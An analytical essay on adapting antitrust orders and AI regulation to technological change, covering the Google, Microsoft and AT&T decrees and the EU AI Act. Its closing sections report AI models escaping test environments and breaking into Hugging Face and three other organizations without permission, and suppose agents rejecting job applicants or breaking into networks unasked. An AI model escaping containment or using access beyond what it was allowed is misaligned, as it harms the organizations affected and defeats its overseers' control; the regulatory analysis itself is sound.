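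The Justice Department praised the order but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. With this ruling, and counting *FTC v. Meta*, the US antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, as reported in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

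### Break-ups and conduct orders when technology changes

A break-up is slow to carry out but needs little supervision afterward. Once another company owns AdX, Google has no reason to favor it, and nobody has to rewrite the order when auction software changes. The Department of Justice told Brinkema that conduct rules would make the court and the plaintiffs "ad tech bureaucrats", supervising a company that had every incentive to resist. The plaintiffs also offered evidence that whenever Google dropped an auction policy its customers disliked, it found a new way to favor itself. Rules written for today's auctions may not cover the next way it finds.

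A break-up depends on guessing which asset will matter. Selling Chrome would help competition most if people keep searching mainly through browsers, and much less if they switch to AI assistants. A sale is also hard to undo. In the ad tech case, Google's lawyers warned of a process that would be "messy, risky and long, with no guarantee of success", according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

A conduct order can start sooner, and a court can revise it. But a company can comply fully without anything changing in the market, as the European Commission discovered with Microsoft. In March 2004, after a five-year investigation, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by, among other things, building Windows Media Player into Windows. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft could still sell the full version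 and did not have to charge less for the reduced one.

Microsoft released the reduced version, Windows XP N, in 2005 at the same price as the full one. In April 2006, Microsoft reported that it had sold 1,787 copies of XP N in Europe, about 0.005% of the 35.5 million copies of Windows XP sold overall.

YouTube opened in 2005 and played video inside the browser, so people had less need for a separate media player. But the remedy would probably have failed even if the technology had not changed, because buyers got less for the same price, a flaw that a faster investigation would not have fixed.

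The Google search order is better designed in this respect because it gives competitors data they told the court they wanted. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's sales figure will be how many companies qualify for the data and what share of searches they win with it.

### Did Mehta rely on competition that had not arrived?

Critics say Mehta treated a predicted rival as if it were already restraining Google. MLex called him "uncharacteristically optimistic" about market forces. Montoya argues that the opposite of what Mehta expected has happened since the ruling.

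The criticism does not fit Mehta's opinion as a whole. He found that Google still had no true competitor in search, and he ordered it to share data because banning exclusive contracts alone would not restore competition. The criticism fits his decision on payments better. He accepted that the payments helped keep the market closed, but he allowed them partly because he hoped AI companies could compete anyway.

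Defenders of the judges' caution point to the harm a mistake could do in a fast-moving market. According to TechSpot, Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said after the ad tech ruling that innovation might have to be "the more competitive force than litigation". In the search case, a payment ban would have taken billions of dollars from companies that had broken no law, and it would have achieved little if chatbots were about to erode Google's position anyway.

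Events since then partly support each side. Chatbot use has grown enormously. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so a competitor can reach the public without being the default in Safari. Yet Google has not visibly suffered. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported that search revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 17% higher than a year earlier. Google's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, up 25%, according to AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*, though that figure includes more than search.

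Google has also gained many chatbot users. Alphabet reported that the Gemini app had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and more than 750 million in February 2026. This growth weakens the assumption that the rise of chatbots would mainly benefit Google's competitors. It is not evidence that the order failed, because the order took effect only in February 2026 and better models may explain much of the growth.

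So far, Mehta has been right that AI companies could attract users, but he was too hopeful if he expected this to loosen Google's hold on search quickly. The case for reconsidering the payments is stronger now than in September 2025. A partial ban, perhaps limited to the largest contracts or to AI products, might harm phone and browser makers less than a complete one. Mehta declined to consider a partial ban in 2025 because he had too little evidence, so the plaintiffs would need to supply that evidence if they returned to him.

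## Court orders that can be revised after they are made

If the plaintiffs in the search case go back to Mehta for a ban on payments, they will be asking him to change an order already in force, which US judges have the power to do. Rule 60(b)(5) of the federal rules of civil procedure lets a court release a party from a judgment when "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable", and courts had an inherent power to adapt continuing orders long before that rule existed. Many antitrust judgments also include a clause that lets either side apply for changes at any time.

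The disputes are about how much must have changed, and who has to prove it.

### What the person asking must prove

The strict test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). In 1920 the five largest American meatpackers had agreed to a consent decree that kept them out of 144 other lines of trade, mostly groceries. Ten years later, Swift and Armour asked to return to those trades. They said that chain stores had grown powerful and that the packers now competed with one another. The trial court agreed to let them sell groceries wholesale, but the Supreme Court reversed.

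Justice Cardozo wrote that only a clear showing of "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions" would justify changing the decree. He found that the dangers behind it had not become "attenuated to a shadow", because the packers were still big enough to starve out smaller grocers. Two justices dissented because they thought the changes in the food trade were real and that letting the packers spread their costs over more products would lower prices.

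In the 1950s the packers again asked the court to change the decree, and they lost again. *United States v. Swift & Company* (Hoffman, 1960) describes a hearing with three and a half months of oral testimony, more than 8,000 pages of transcript and nearly 1,000 exhibits. In 1971 the decree was still in force as originally written.

The more flexible test comes from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with a single cell for each person awaiting trial, based on a forecast that the number of inmates would fall. The number rose instead, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The lower courts applied the *Swift* test and refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this test was too rigid for orders that reform public institutions.

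Under *Rufo*, a party that wants an order revised must first prove a significant change in facts or law. A change in facts can qualify if it makes compliance much more onerous, makes the order unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or makes enforcement harmful to the public. The proposed revision must then be "suitably tailored" to what changed. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party ordinarily cannot rely on events it actually anticipated when it agreed to the terms.

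Two appeals courts extended *Rufo* to antitrust decrees in 1995 but kept an older condition that any change a company requests must not defeat the decree's main purpose. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, thought the extension went too far even with this condition. He argued that because markets always change, a company could sign a decree and later use ordinary market change to escape it. Enforcers, who were settling more than 70% of their antitrust cases through such decrees, would then become reluctant to settle. He added that flexibility was unnecessary because the Justice Department now generally limited its decrees to ten years. This last argument is weak for computing, where a product can go through several generations in ten years.

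Plaintiffs who want a stricter order can instead rely on *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1968), in which the Supreme Court held that a judge may tighten an antitrust order that has failed to achieve its "principal objects". If both sides agree on a change, the court asks only whether it serves the public interest.

| Who asks for the change | What they must show |
|---|---|
| The company, with the government opposed | A significant change in facts or law, a revision tailored to it, and no damage to the order's main purpose |
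| The government, with the company opposed | That the order has not achieved its principal objects, or that circumstances have changed significantly |
| Both together | That the change is in the public interest |

These tests apply to orders made after a trial as well as to consent decrees, so they would govern a return to Mehta.

The rule about anticipated events could make orders about AI hard to revise. A developer that accepts an order in 2027 can hardly say later that it did not expect new models. It might still argue that it did not expect a particular change, such as a switch from one large model to many small ones. *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a case about teaching English to schoolchildren in Arizona, gives some support for treating a new method as a changed circumstance. The U.S. Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider whether a switch to a different teaching method justified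 relief. The parties could avoid much of this argument by listing the technical assumptions behind an order and stating which ones would justify reopening it if they no longer held.

### The Microsoft judgment and its late documentation

After the appeals court threw out the break-up of Microsoft in 2001, the Justice Department and nine states settled with the company. Other states, led by California, went to a hearing on remedies. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered nearly identical judgments for both groups in November 2002. The judgments barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed competing software and from making various exclusive deals.

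The settlement also required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges data with Microsoft's servers. A competitor that knew the protocols could build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Programs could then run on those servers instead of on the PC, and customers would depend less on Windows. The department wanted this requirement because it feared that fast change in software would otherwise make the decree obsolete.

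Competitors could use the protocols only if Microsoft explained them in writing, and everyone expected usable documentation by February 2003. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, about ten technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages in nine months. In January 2004 the plaintiffs received a complaint that the pages were incomplete, and after their own inquiry they concluded that the documentation needed substantial revision. Microsoft issued a new version that December, but it was still inadequate. A one-year plan to fix it was then delayed by ten months, and Microsoft admitted that it had underestimated the scale of the job.

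A technical committee that the settlement had created to monitor compliance found most of the faults. Its three members were software experts independent of Microsoft. Microsoft paid for the committee, but it answered to the plaintiffs. In early 2006 it checked Microsoft's proposed fixes for 58 serious faults and found that only five fully solved the problem, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006). Microsoft then decided to rewrite much of the documentation. It had more than 210 employees on the work by May 2006 and about 630 by January 2008, the latter figure including those preparing similar documents for the European Commission.

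### Three extensions

The judgments were due to expire in November 2007. The parties and the judge prolonged them three times.

In 2006 Microsoft agreed to keep the licensing duty in force until November 2009. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006) also let the plaintiffs seek an extension of up to three years, which Microsoft promised not to oppose, and named the executive who had to run the rewrite. Separately, Microsoft waived its license fees until the documents were substantially complete. Because both sides consented, Kollar-Kotelly approved the motion about a week after they filed it.

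The Justice Department opposed the second extension, which a group of states requested in October 2007. The states wanted five more years of the other provisions, such as the ban on punishing computer makers. In its *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2007), the department argued that those provisions had served their purpose and that companies would be less willing to settle if a court could prolong what they had agreed to. It also noted that New York and its allies had themselves said two months earlier that the judgments had achieved their goals.

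Kollar-Kotelly ruled in January 2008, about three and a half months after the first request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008) explains that she had designed the provisions to work together, but they had never done so because the documentation was still unusable. She held that this justified an extension under both *Rufo* and *United Shoe*. But she extended the other provisions only to November 2009, when the licensing duty was due to end, and preferred to reassess the need for oversight in steps.

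In April 2009 both sides in the Microsoft antitrust case asked the court to extend the judgments by 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment* gives the quality of the technical documentation as the reason. Reviewers had listed 1,716 unresolved faults in more than 30,000 pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Status Conference* (2009). The technical committee had estimated that 18 months would be long enough to review the documents that competitors were most likely to use. The judgments expired on May 12, 2011, thirteen years after the complaints.

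All three extensions were a response to Microsoft's late compliance. Kollar-Kotelly found that no advance in technology or change in the market explained the delay, and that Microsoft could have produced good documents from the start with enough staff. In 2002 she had chosen a term of five years, half the usual length, because she thought nobody could write a remedy suited to "the needs of a rapidly changing industry in 2012". With the extensions, the order ran until 2011.

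By then, computing had begun moving from PCs to smartphones. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, a few months before the original expiry date, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. In the last quarter of 2010, manufacturers shipped more smartphones than PCs for the first time. The judgments did not cover these devices because their definition of a personal computer expressly excluded telephones and handheld computers. Extending the judgments' term could not change what they covered.

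### Did the judgment help Microsoft's later rivals?

The best evidence that it did comes from new versions of Windows. The plaintiffs and the committee began discussing Windows Vista with Microsoft in 2004, more than two years before its public release, and got the company to change how users would choose default programs. In 2007, after Google complained about the search tool built into Vista, Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makers select a different one. Firefox and Chrome launched while Microsoft was under orders not to punish computer makers for installing them, which weakens Thierer's claim that they succeeded without any regulatory remedy.

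In 2009 Microsoft dropped parts of a marketing program after computer makers and software companies objected. A lawyer for the states told the court that the states could not have responded to those complaints if the court order's provisions had lapsed. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the company would have listened to its partners anyway.

The California group was much less impressed with the order as a whole. In 2007 it reported "little or no discernible impact" on market shares and noted that no computer maker had yet shipped a rival browser as the default. The department answered that the judgment was meant to stop Microsoft from blocking rivals, not to require computer makers to choose them. That is a fair reading of the order, but it means Microsoft could comply fully and the market might still change little, as happened with Windows XP N in Europe.

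The licensing duty has the weakest record of results. By spring 2009, 52 companies had taken licenses, and Microsoft knew of 15 that were selling products based on them. People had downloaded the documents more than 380,000 times, but downloads are weak evidence of competition. The most important challenges to Microsoft came from Google's web services and from phones, neither of which needed the server protocols.

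The ban on retaliation probably made it safer for companies to offer alternatives on Windows, which may have helped Google while it still depended largely on PCs. Nobody can say how Microsoft would have treated Google without the order. The protocols reached competitors in usable form too late to matter much.

### The AT&T decree and its waivers

The decree that broke up AT&T could be adapted in a different way. In 1982 AT&T agreed with the Justice Department to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which became part of seven regional "Baby Bells" in 1984. Each Baby Bell still had a monopoly on local calls in its region. To stop them from using those monopolies to take over related markets, the decree banned them from long-distance service, from manufacturing telephone equipment, and from information services such as electronic databases. They also needed permission to enter businesses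 outside telecommunications.

A Baby Bell could get a ban waived if it showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. It applied first to the Justice Department, which collected comments from competitors and other interested companies, negotiated over conditions and decided whether to support the request. The application then went to Judge Harold Greene, who heard any objections and ruled. The losing side could appeal.

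This let the decree adjust to technology its drafters had not planned for. They had divided the country into calling areas designed for wired telephones, and any call between two areas counted as long-distance. A mobile network might cover several areas, so the Baby Bells needed waivers to serve customers who drove across a boundary.

The volume of requests soon became a problem, as the companies filed well over a hundred, on subjects from real estate to foreign ventures. In the early years the department could clear simple ones within months, but by the early 1990s the Baby Bells were complaining of waits of several years. The dates of individual requests support much of this complaint, although the companies wanted the decree abolished and so had an interest in making the process look bad.

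The department recommended ending the ban on information services in February 1987. Greene refused that September. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider, holding that he should have applied the public-interest test because none of the parties to the decree opposed the change. He lifted the ban in July 1991 but suspended his ruling during the appeal, and the D.C. Circuit ended the suspension in October. The change took more than four and a half years, even though the government supported it from the beginning.

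The court could rule faster on a single transaction. In 1993 AT&T agreed to buy McCaw, the largest mobile phone company, which owned stakes in networks alongside some of the Baby Bells. The decree barred AT&T from acquiring such interests. Greene granted a waiver in August 1994, about a year after the agreement, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 1995 in one of the two decisions that brought *Rufo* into antitrust law. As Goldfarb notes, the court found that the change would not undermine the decree's primary purpose.

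In 1994, four of the Baby Bells asked Greene to end the decree altogether. Before he ruled, Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which replaced the decree's restrictions with rules enforced mainly by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A Baby Bell that wanted to offer long-distance service in its own region had to meet a 14-point checklist, which included letting competitors connect to its local network. The FCC had to decide each application within 90 days, after consulting the Justice Department.

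The deadline produced prompt decisions, but the early ones were refusals. The first approval, for New York, came in December 1999, and the companies did not have approval in every state until December 2003. Most of the remaining delay came from satisfying the checklist. A deadline cannot shorten that work, but a company can learn from a clear refusal what it still has to do.

### Judgments that nobody ended

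Until the late 1970s, the Justice Department usually put no end date in its antitrust judgments. In 2018 it began a review of nearly 1,300 that were still formally in force, some of them more than a century old. It posted lists of those it considered obsolete, invited comments and then asked the courts to end them, often in batches. By 2020 the courts had ended several hundred.

The best-known were the Paramount decrees, which came out of a 1948 Supreme Court ruling against the major film studios. They required the studios to separate from their cinema chains and restricted how they licensed films, at a time when most cinemas had one screen and a new film opened in a few large theaters before reaching others. In 2019 the department asked a court in New York to end the decrees, arguing that multiplexes, home video and streaming had transformed the business. The judge agreed in August 2020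 but kept two of the licensing restrictions for another two years so that cinemas could adjust.

Courts had to deal with other old orders one at a time. A 1956 decree against IBM covered punch-card tabulating machines as well as computers, and its last provisions expired only in 2001. Kodak spent the early 1990s getting courts to lift 1921 and 1954 decrees that restricted how it sold film and photo processing.

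A company subject to an obsolete judgment may not bother to contest it, and the government has little reason to spend staff time on it. The order can then last for decades without doing any good, and can still restrict a company that enters a related business. An end date avoids this with almost no downside. Legislatures put expiry dates in some statutes for the same reason.

### Designing an order for an AI developer

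Suppose a court finds that an AI developer illegally prevented other companies' software from working with its popular assistant, and orders the developer to publish and license the necessary interfaces. The Microsoft and AT&T cases suggest five choices in drafting that order.

A fixed term of perhaps four or five years would keep the order from lasting longer than it is needed. Microsoft's term began when the judge signed the judgment, so the original five years ran out before competitors had working documents. It would be better to start the term for the licensing duty when an independent expert confirms that the interfaces work, which would give the developer a reason to comply quickly. This would make the order's length uncertain, since a technical failure could extend it for years even if the developer acted in good faith, and the parties might dispute the date of compliance. A maximum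 total length would limit that uncertainty.

The Microsoft judgments let the plaintiffs seek a two-year extension if a court found "willful and systematic violations". Nobody used that clause, because the parties negotiated over each problem and the judge never had to make such a finding. She instead extended the judgments under her general power to modify them. An AI order should therefore allow an extension when compliance is late, even if nobody is to blame, and limit each extension to a year or two. This would make the order's end date less certain for the developer, which may demand something in return or refuse to settle, as the Justice Department warned in 2007.

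Judges and government lawyers needed a technical committee to find the faults in Microsoft's documents. Kollar-Kotelly called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments, and even the California group, which had opposed having one, hired an expert to work alongside it. Mehta put a similar committee in the Google judgment. But this kind of monitoring is expensive. The Microsoft committee planned to have about 35 engineers reviewing documents by 2009. It had also taken over work that Microsoft had promised to do, which helped competitors but eased Microsoft's burden. A monitor for an AI developer would need access to unreleased models and internal code, and each person with that access would add to the risk of theft. The order should let the monitor test the developer's work and leave the repairs to the developer.

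**A deadline for deciding requests.** The AT&T waivers show how delays can build up when one office and one judge have to approve every adjustment. The order could give the monitor 30 days to report on a request and the plaintiffs another 30 to object. Unopposed minor changes would take effect automatically, and contested requests would go to the judge, with a target of, say, 90 days for a decision. Kollar-Kotelly took three and a half months in 2007 and 2008, which suggests that this target is demanding but realistic when the judge already knows the case.

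Faster decisions would leave less time for evidence. The deadline also needs a default outcome for requests the court doesn't decide in time. Granting them automatically would let the developer win by filing more requests than the court can handle, while denying them automatically may force the developer to maintain an interface that nobody uses. In a case about access, wrongly denying a request usually does less harm than wrongly granting one, but an order that prescribes a safety measure might need to grant requests by default if the measure turned out to be dangerous.

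**Successor products.** Courts generally enforce a decree as it is worded, even when a broader reading would better serve its purpose. The 1920 meatpackers' decree kept Armour out of the grocery business, but the Supreme Court held in 1971 that it did not stop a company that dealt in some of the banned goods from buying Armour. An order that covers only a named AI model would be easy to escape by renaming or replacing the model.

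The Microsoft judgments covered named products "and their successors", as well as future software that performed listed functions, such as browsing the web or sending email. This worked for new versions of Windows but less well for new kinds of product. For example, rival software received some of the protections only if its maker had distributed at least a million copies in the United States in the previous year. That test was written for installed programs and was awkward to apply to a service that people use through a website.

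For an AI assistant, "successor" could mean a retrained version of the same model, a smaller model trained on its outputs, or an agent that uses several models from different companies. A definition based on function, like the one Mehta chose for generative AI products, would make it unnecessary to trace how these models are related. The order could cover any service through which the developer lets the public give instructions to an AI system in ordinary language, on any device. Because such a broad definition may cover a harmless product that the court never examined, the developer should be able to ask for an exemption.

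The order also has to say what happens to products released near its end. In 2009 the parties agreed that the judgments would not cover a version of Windows first sold after they expired, even if Microsoft had written its code earlier. They also agreed that the plaintiffs could ask to review a version likely to come out before expiry. Microsoft expected about three years between major versions, so the cutoff had little effect. An AI developer that releases models every few months could avoid the order by holding a model back until the week after expiry. Covering any model that the developer began testing with customers before expiry would prevent most of this avoidance, but the developer would have to report its unreleased products to the monitor.

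## What a rule applies to

Legislators face the same difficulty as a judge who has to define an AI product's "successor", but their wording is much harder to correct later. They can attach a duty to a named technology, an intended purpose, a model, a developer, an event such as market release, or a harm. Each choice depends on an assumption about the technology. A capability shift, meaning a large enough change in what AI systems can do or how they do it, can make that assumption false.

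| The rule applies to | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A named technology | A license for face-recognition cameras | Cameras that identify people by how they walk |
| An intended purpose | Safety tests for software sold to diagnose patients | A system that can diagnose patients but is sold for no particular purpose |
| A model | A test of each new model | Products that gain abilities by combining several models or adding tools |
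| A developer | Duties for companies that spend heavily on training | Small companies that reach the same capabilities cheaply |
| An event | A risk assessment before market release | Models that can do damage while their developer is still testing them |
| A harm | Punishment for breaking into a computer | An AI agent that breaks in without anyone having intended it |

Most laws combine several of these. The EU's AI Act uses purposes, models and market release, so it can go out of date in several ways.

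Lawyers call a rule technology-specific if it names a technology or describes how the technology works. A technology-neutral rule describes a function or a result and applies to anything that performs the function or produces the result.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a technology-specific law that did not cover the next important device. Digital audio tape recorders could make copies as good as the original, and record companies feared that people would keep copying each other's copies. As a compromise, Congress required manufacturers to pay royalties on digital recorders and blank media, and to build in a system that let people copy an original recording but not the copy. In return, the Act protected people who copied music at home from copyright suits.

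The Act applied these duties only to a "digital audio recording device", which had to be designed or marketed mainly for copying a "digital musical recording". It defined such a recording as a physical object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. An object that also held computer programs did not qualify.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a portable player that stored about an hour of music as MP3 files. Owners copied songs from a CD to their computer's hard drive, and from there to the Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America sued in October under the Audio Home Recording Act, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in June 1999. The court reasoned that a hard drive holds programs as well as music, so it was not a digital musical recording, and the Act did not cover a device that copied from one. The trial judge had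 warned that any manufacturer could then escape the Act by passing the music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress had created the loophole on purpose.

Congress had deliberately left general-purpose computers out. In 1992 this exemption did record companies little harm, because a few uncompressed songs would have filled a typical home computer's hard drive. MP3 compression then made each song about a tenth of the size, and hard drives grew. The exempt computers became the main way people copied music, while digital audio tape never caught on with American consumers.

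### A neutral definition that also failed

Defining a product by its function would have kept the Rio within the Act, but a functional definition can also contain an assumption. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) gives an example from EU telecoms law. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.

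In 2002 the EU defined a communications network as essentially any system that conveys signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. That definition has since accommodated many new technologies. The same directive defined a communications service as one consisting "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". This definition is less neutral because it assumes that the company offering the service also carries the signals. Skype did not fit that assumption, since it supplied software and its users' calls traveled over other companies' networks.

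Meyers and colleagues describe the result as a constant source of complaints, because traditional phone companies had duties that comparable internet services did not. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old definition covered Skype's paid calls to ordinary phone numbers. The following week it held that the definition did not cover Gmail. By then the EU had replaced the old definition with one that included internet-based services.

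### How the EU redesigned the AI Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, covered almost every technique for building AI. But it sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and marketing. A system for screening job applicants or grading exams was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the only requirement was that users had to be told they were dealing with a machine.

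ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the draft could not assign its model to one level of risk. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that the same model could offer a medical diagnosis, which was high-risk, or write a story, which was not. It could also write software, whose risk depended on what the software was for.

The final Act, adopted in June 2024, kept the purpose-based categories for AI systems and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Providers must document these models and give information to companies that build products on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

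The change was less sudden than Schrepel's account suggests. EU governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the position they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release already included rules for it. But those rules still depended on purpose, because they extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk task. The European Parliament proposed duties for the models themselves in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final design that December.

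### Could broader wording have absorbed the change?

Schrepel uses this history to argue that well-drafted general principles do not remove the need for later revision. He points out that the 2021 draft avoided narrow technical terms and still failed. Judges can use broad language to fit an unexpected product into an existing category, but they cannot repair a law whose method of categorizing no longer works. He adds that the EU could replace the design only because the Act was still a draft, and that its structure "would have ossified" if it had become law before November 2022.

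He is right about the draft. A court could have read it in two ways, and neither would have produced sensible duties. The court could have decided that ChatGPT had no particular purpose, which would have left it outside the strict requirements. Or it could have decided that ChatGPT had every purpose its users found, and OpenAI would then have had to show that ChatGPT met the requirements for recruitment, exams, policing and everything else on the list.

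His argument is weaker against broad wording in general, because the draft was broad about techniques but narrow about how companies make and sell AI. The draft assumed that a company builds and sells a system for a single purpose. Meyers and colleagues want the principle of neutrality to cover such assumptions too, and call this "value-chain neutrality". They would give every company involved in an AI product a general duty to share the information that the others need to prevent harm. This might work after release, because nobody can know in advance which company will notice a problem. But somebody has to run the tests before release, and the three authors accept that it can be useful to make one company primarily responsible.

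Neutrality also allows exceptions. Meyers and colleagues cite Ojanen's *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025) for the point that a law can single out a technology if a technical criterion is a reasonable proxy for risk. The chapter on general-purpose models could then count as a justified exception. This reading defends the principle of neutrality but leaves much of Schrepel's case intact, because legislators still had to notice the problem and write the exception.

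Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends a different kind of breadth. He would mostly leave new technology to the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, which judges can extend case by case. He argues that legislators know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Statutes then fix early designs in place, and agencies struggle to update their rules. He gives the recent example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to stop operating in the state.

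ChatGPT is a good example in support of Dickinson's argument. Negligence law never classified software by intended purpose, so nobody had to redesign it when ChatGPT came out in 2022. But negligence law works mainly after someone has been hurt, and the injured person must show who caused the harm. General law does not usually require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report the results to a regulator.

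Existing law also makes assumptions that may not hold for AI. The main US and EU laws against hacking punish intentional unauthorized access to a computer. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network while doing a task that did not call for it, prosecutors may find nobody who had the required intent. The company could still sue the developer or user for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent.

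### AI agents and intended purpose

AI agents are systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions with limited human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents undermine three assumptions in the AI Act: that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles.

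Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used in regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, including education and employment.

Suppose a company sells an agent as a general office assistant. A customer asks it to "deal with the applications" for a job, and it ranks the candidates and rejects half of them. Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the developer never intended the agent for it. Under the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, which the EU has postponed until at least December 2027. A small business that bought the agent could hardly fulfill them, because it did not design the agent and does not have the test results. If the customer had only said "clear my inbox" and the agent had rejected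 the applicants on its own initiative, it would be unclear whether anyone had changed the agent's purpose.

The Act also relies on paperwork completed before release. The provider of a high-risk system must document its design, test its accuracy and robustness, and certify that it meets the requirements. An agent's performance, however, can depend heavily on where people use it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. In the first version, in 2025, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. A later version with better models and tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agent's performance in one office is still weak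 evidence of how it will behave with different people and tools.

The chapter on general-purpose models covers part of this gap. Its rules apply to models used in agents, and providers of the most advanced ones must address risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the company that trains a model may not know that a customer has connected it to a payroll system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen such information gaps. Meyers and colleagues also point out that if an agent runs on a model below the systemic-risk level, the model's provider has no duty to monitor it after release.

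Legislators could instead attach duties to what an agent has permission to do. For example, anyone who lets an agent spend money or reject job applicants might have to keep a record of its actions and name a person who can stop it. Such a rule would cover the office assistant whatever its advertised purpose. But legislators would have to list the actions serious enough to regulate, and update the list as agents gained new abilities.

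### The EU research exemption

Duties that begin at market release can miss harm that happens earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three organizations without permission.

That August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It first used this power within weeks of the incidents, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain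 under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered topics such as security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of the company's yearly sales.

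Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the legal dispute as being over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts AI built and used only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that this exemption is about using AI to do research, whereas Article 2(8) is about work on the AI itself before its deployment. The companies' obvious defense is Article 2(8), because both incidents happened during tests.

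The Commission's best answer is probably in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which seems to exempt development from the Act. One way to reconcile them is that a company selling such models must assess the risks of developing them, even though the Act does not regulate each experiment. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it would be harder to invoke if a model in the incidents was already on sale.

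The Commission might also argue that a model can be "put into service" inside the company that made it. Pistillo finds this plausible when a company builds a model into a system, such as a coding agent, and gives that system to its own staff. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a company that does this with its own model has placed the model on the market. But the same passage exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The argument is also weaker for a test than for daily use by staff. In a version from May 2026, before the incidents became public, Pistillo called it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

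The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet does not fit that definition well.

The exemption can also favor the more dangerous activity. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a model falls outside the exemption for scientific research. An academic who uploads a model with a paper, as many conferences encourage, could therefore have duties that a company privately testing a far more capable model does not.

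The testing exemption, like the exclusion of computers from the 1992 recording law, seemed to carry little risk when legislators wrote it. A model under test could produce bad answers but was unlikely to attack another company. Companies may also use models internally for a long time before releasing them, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4, and may never release some.

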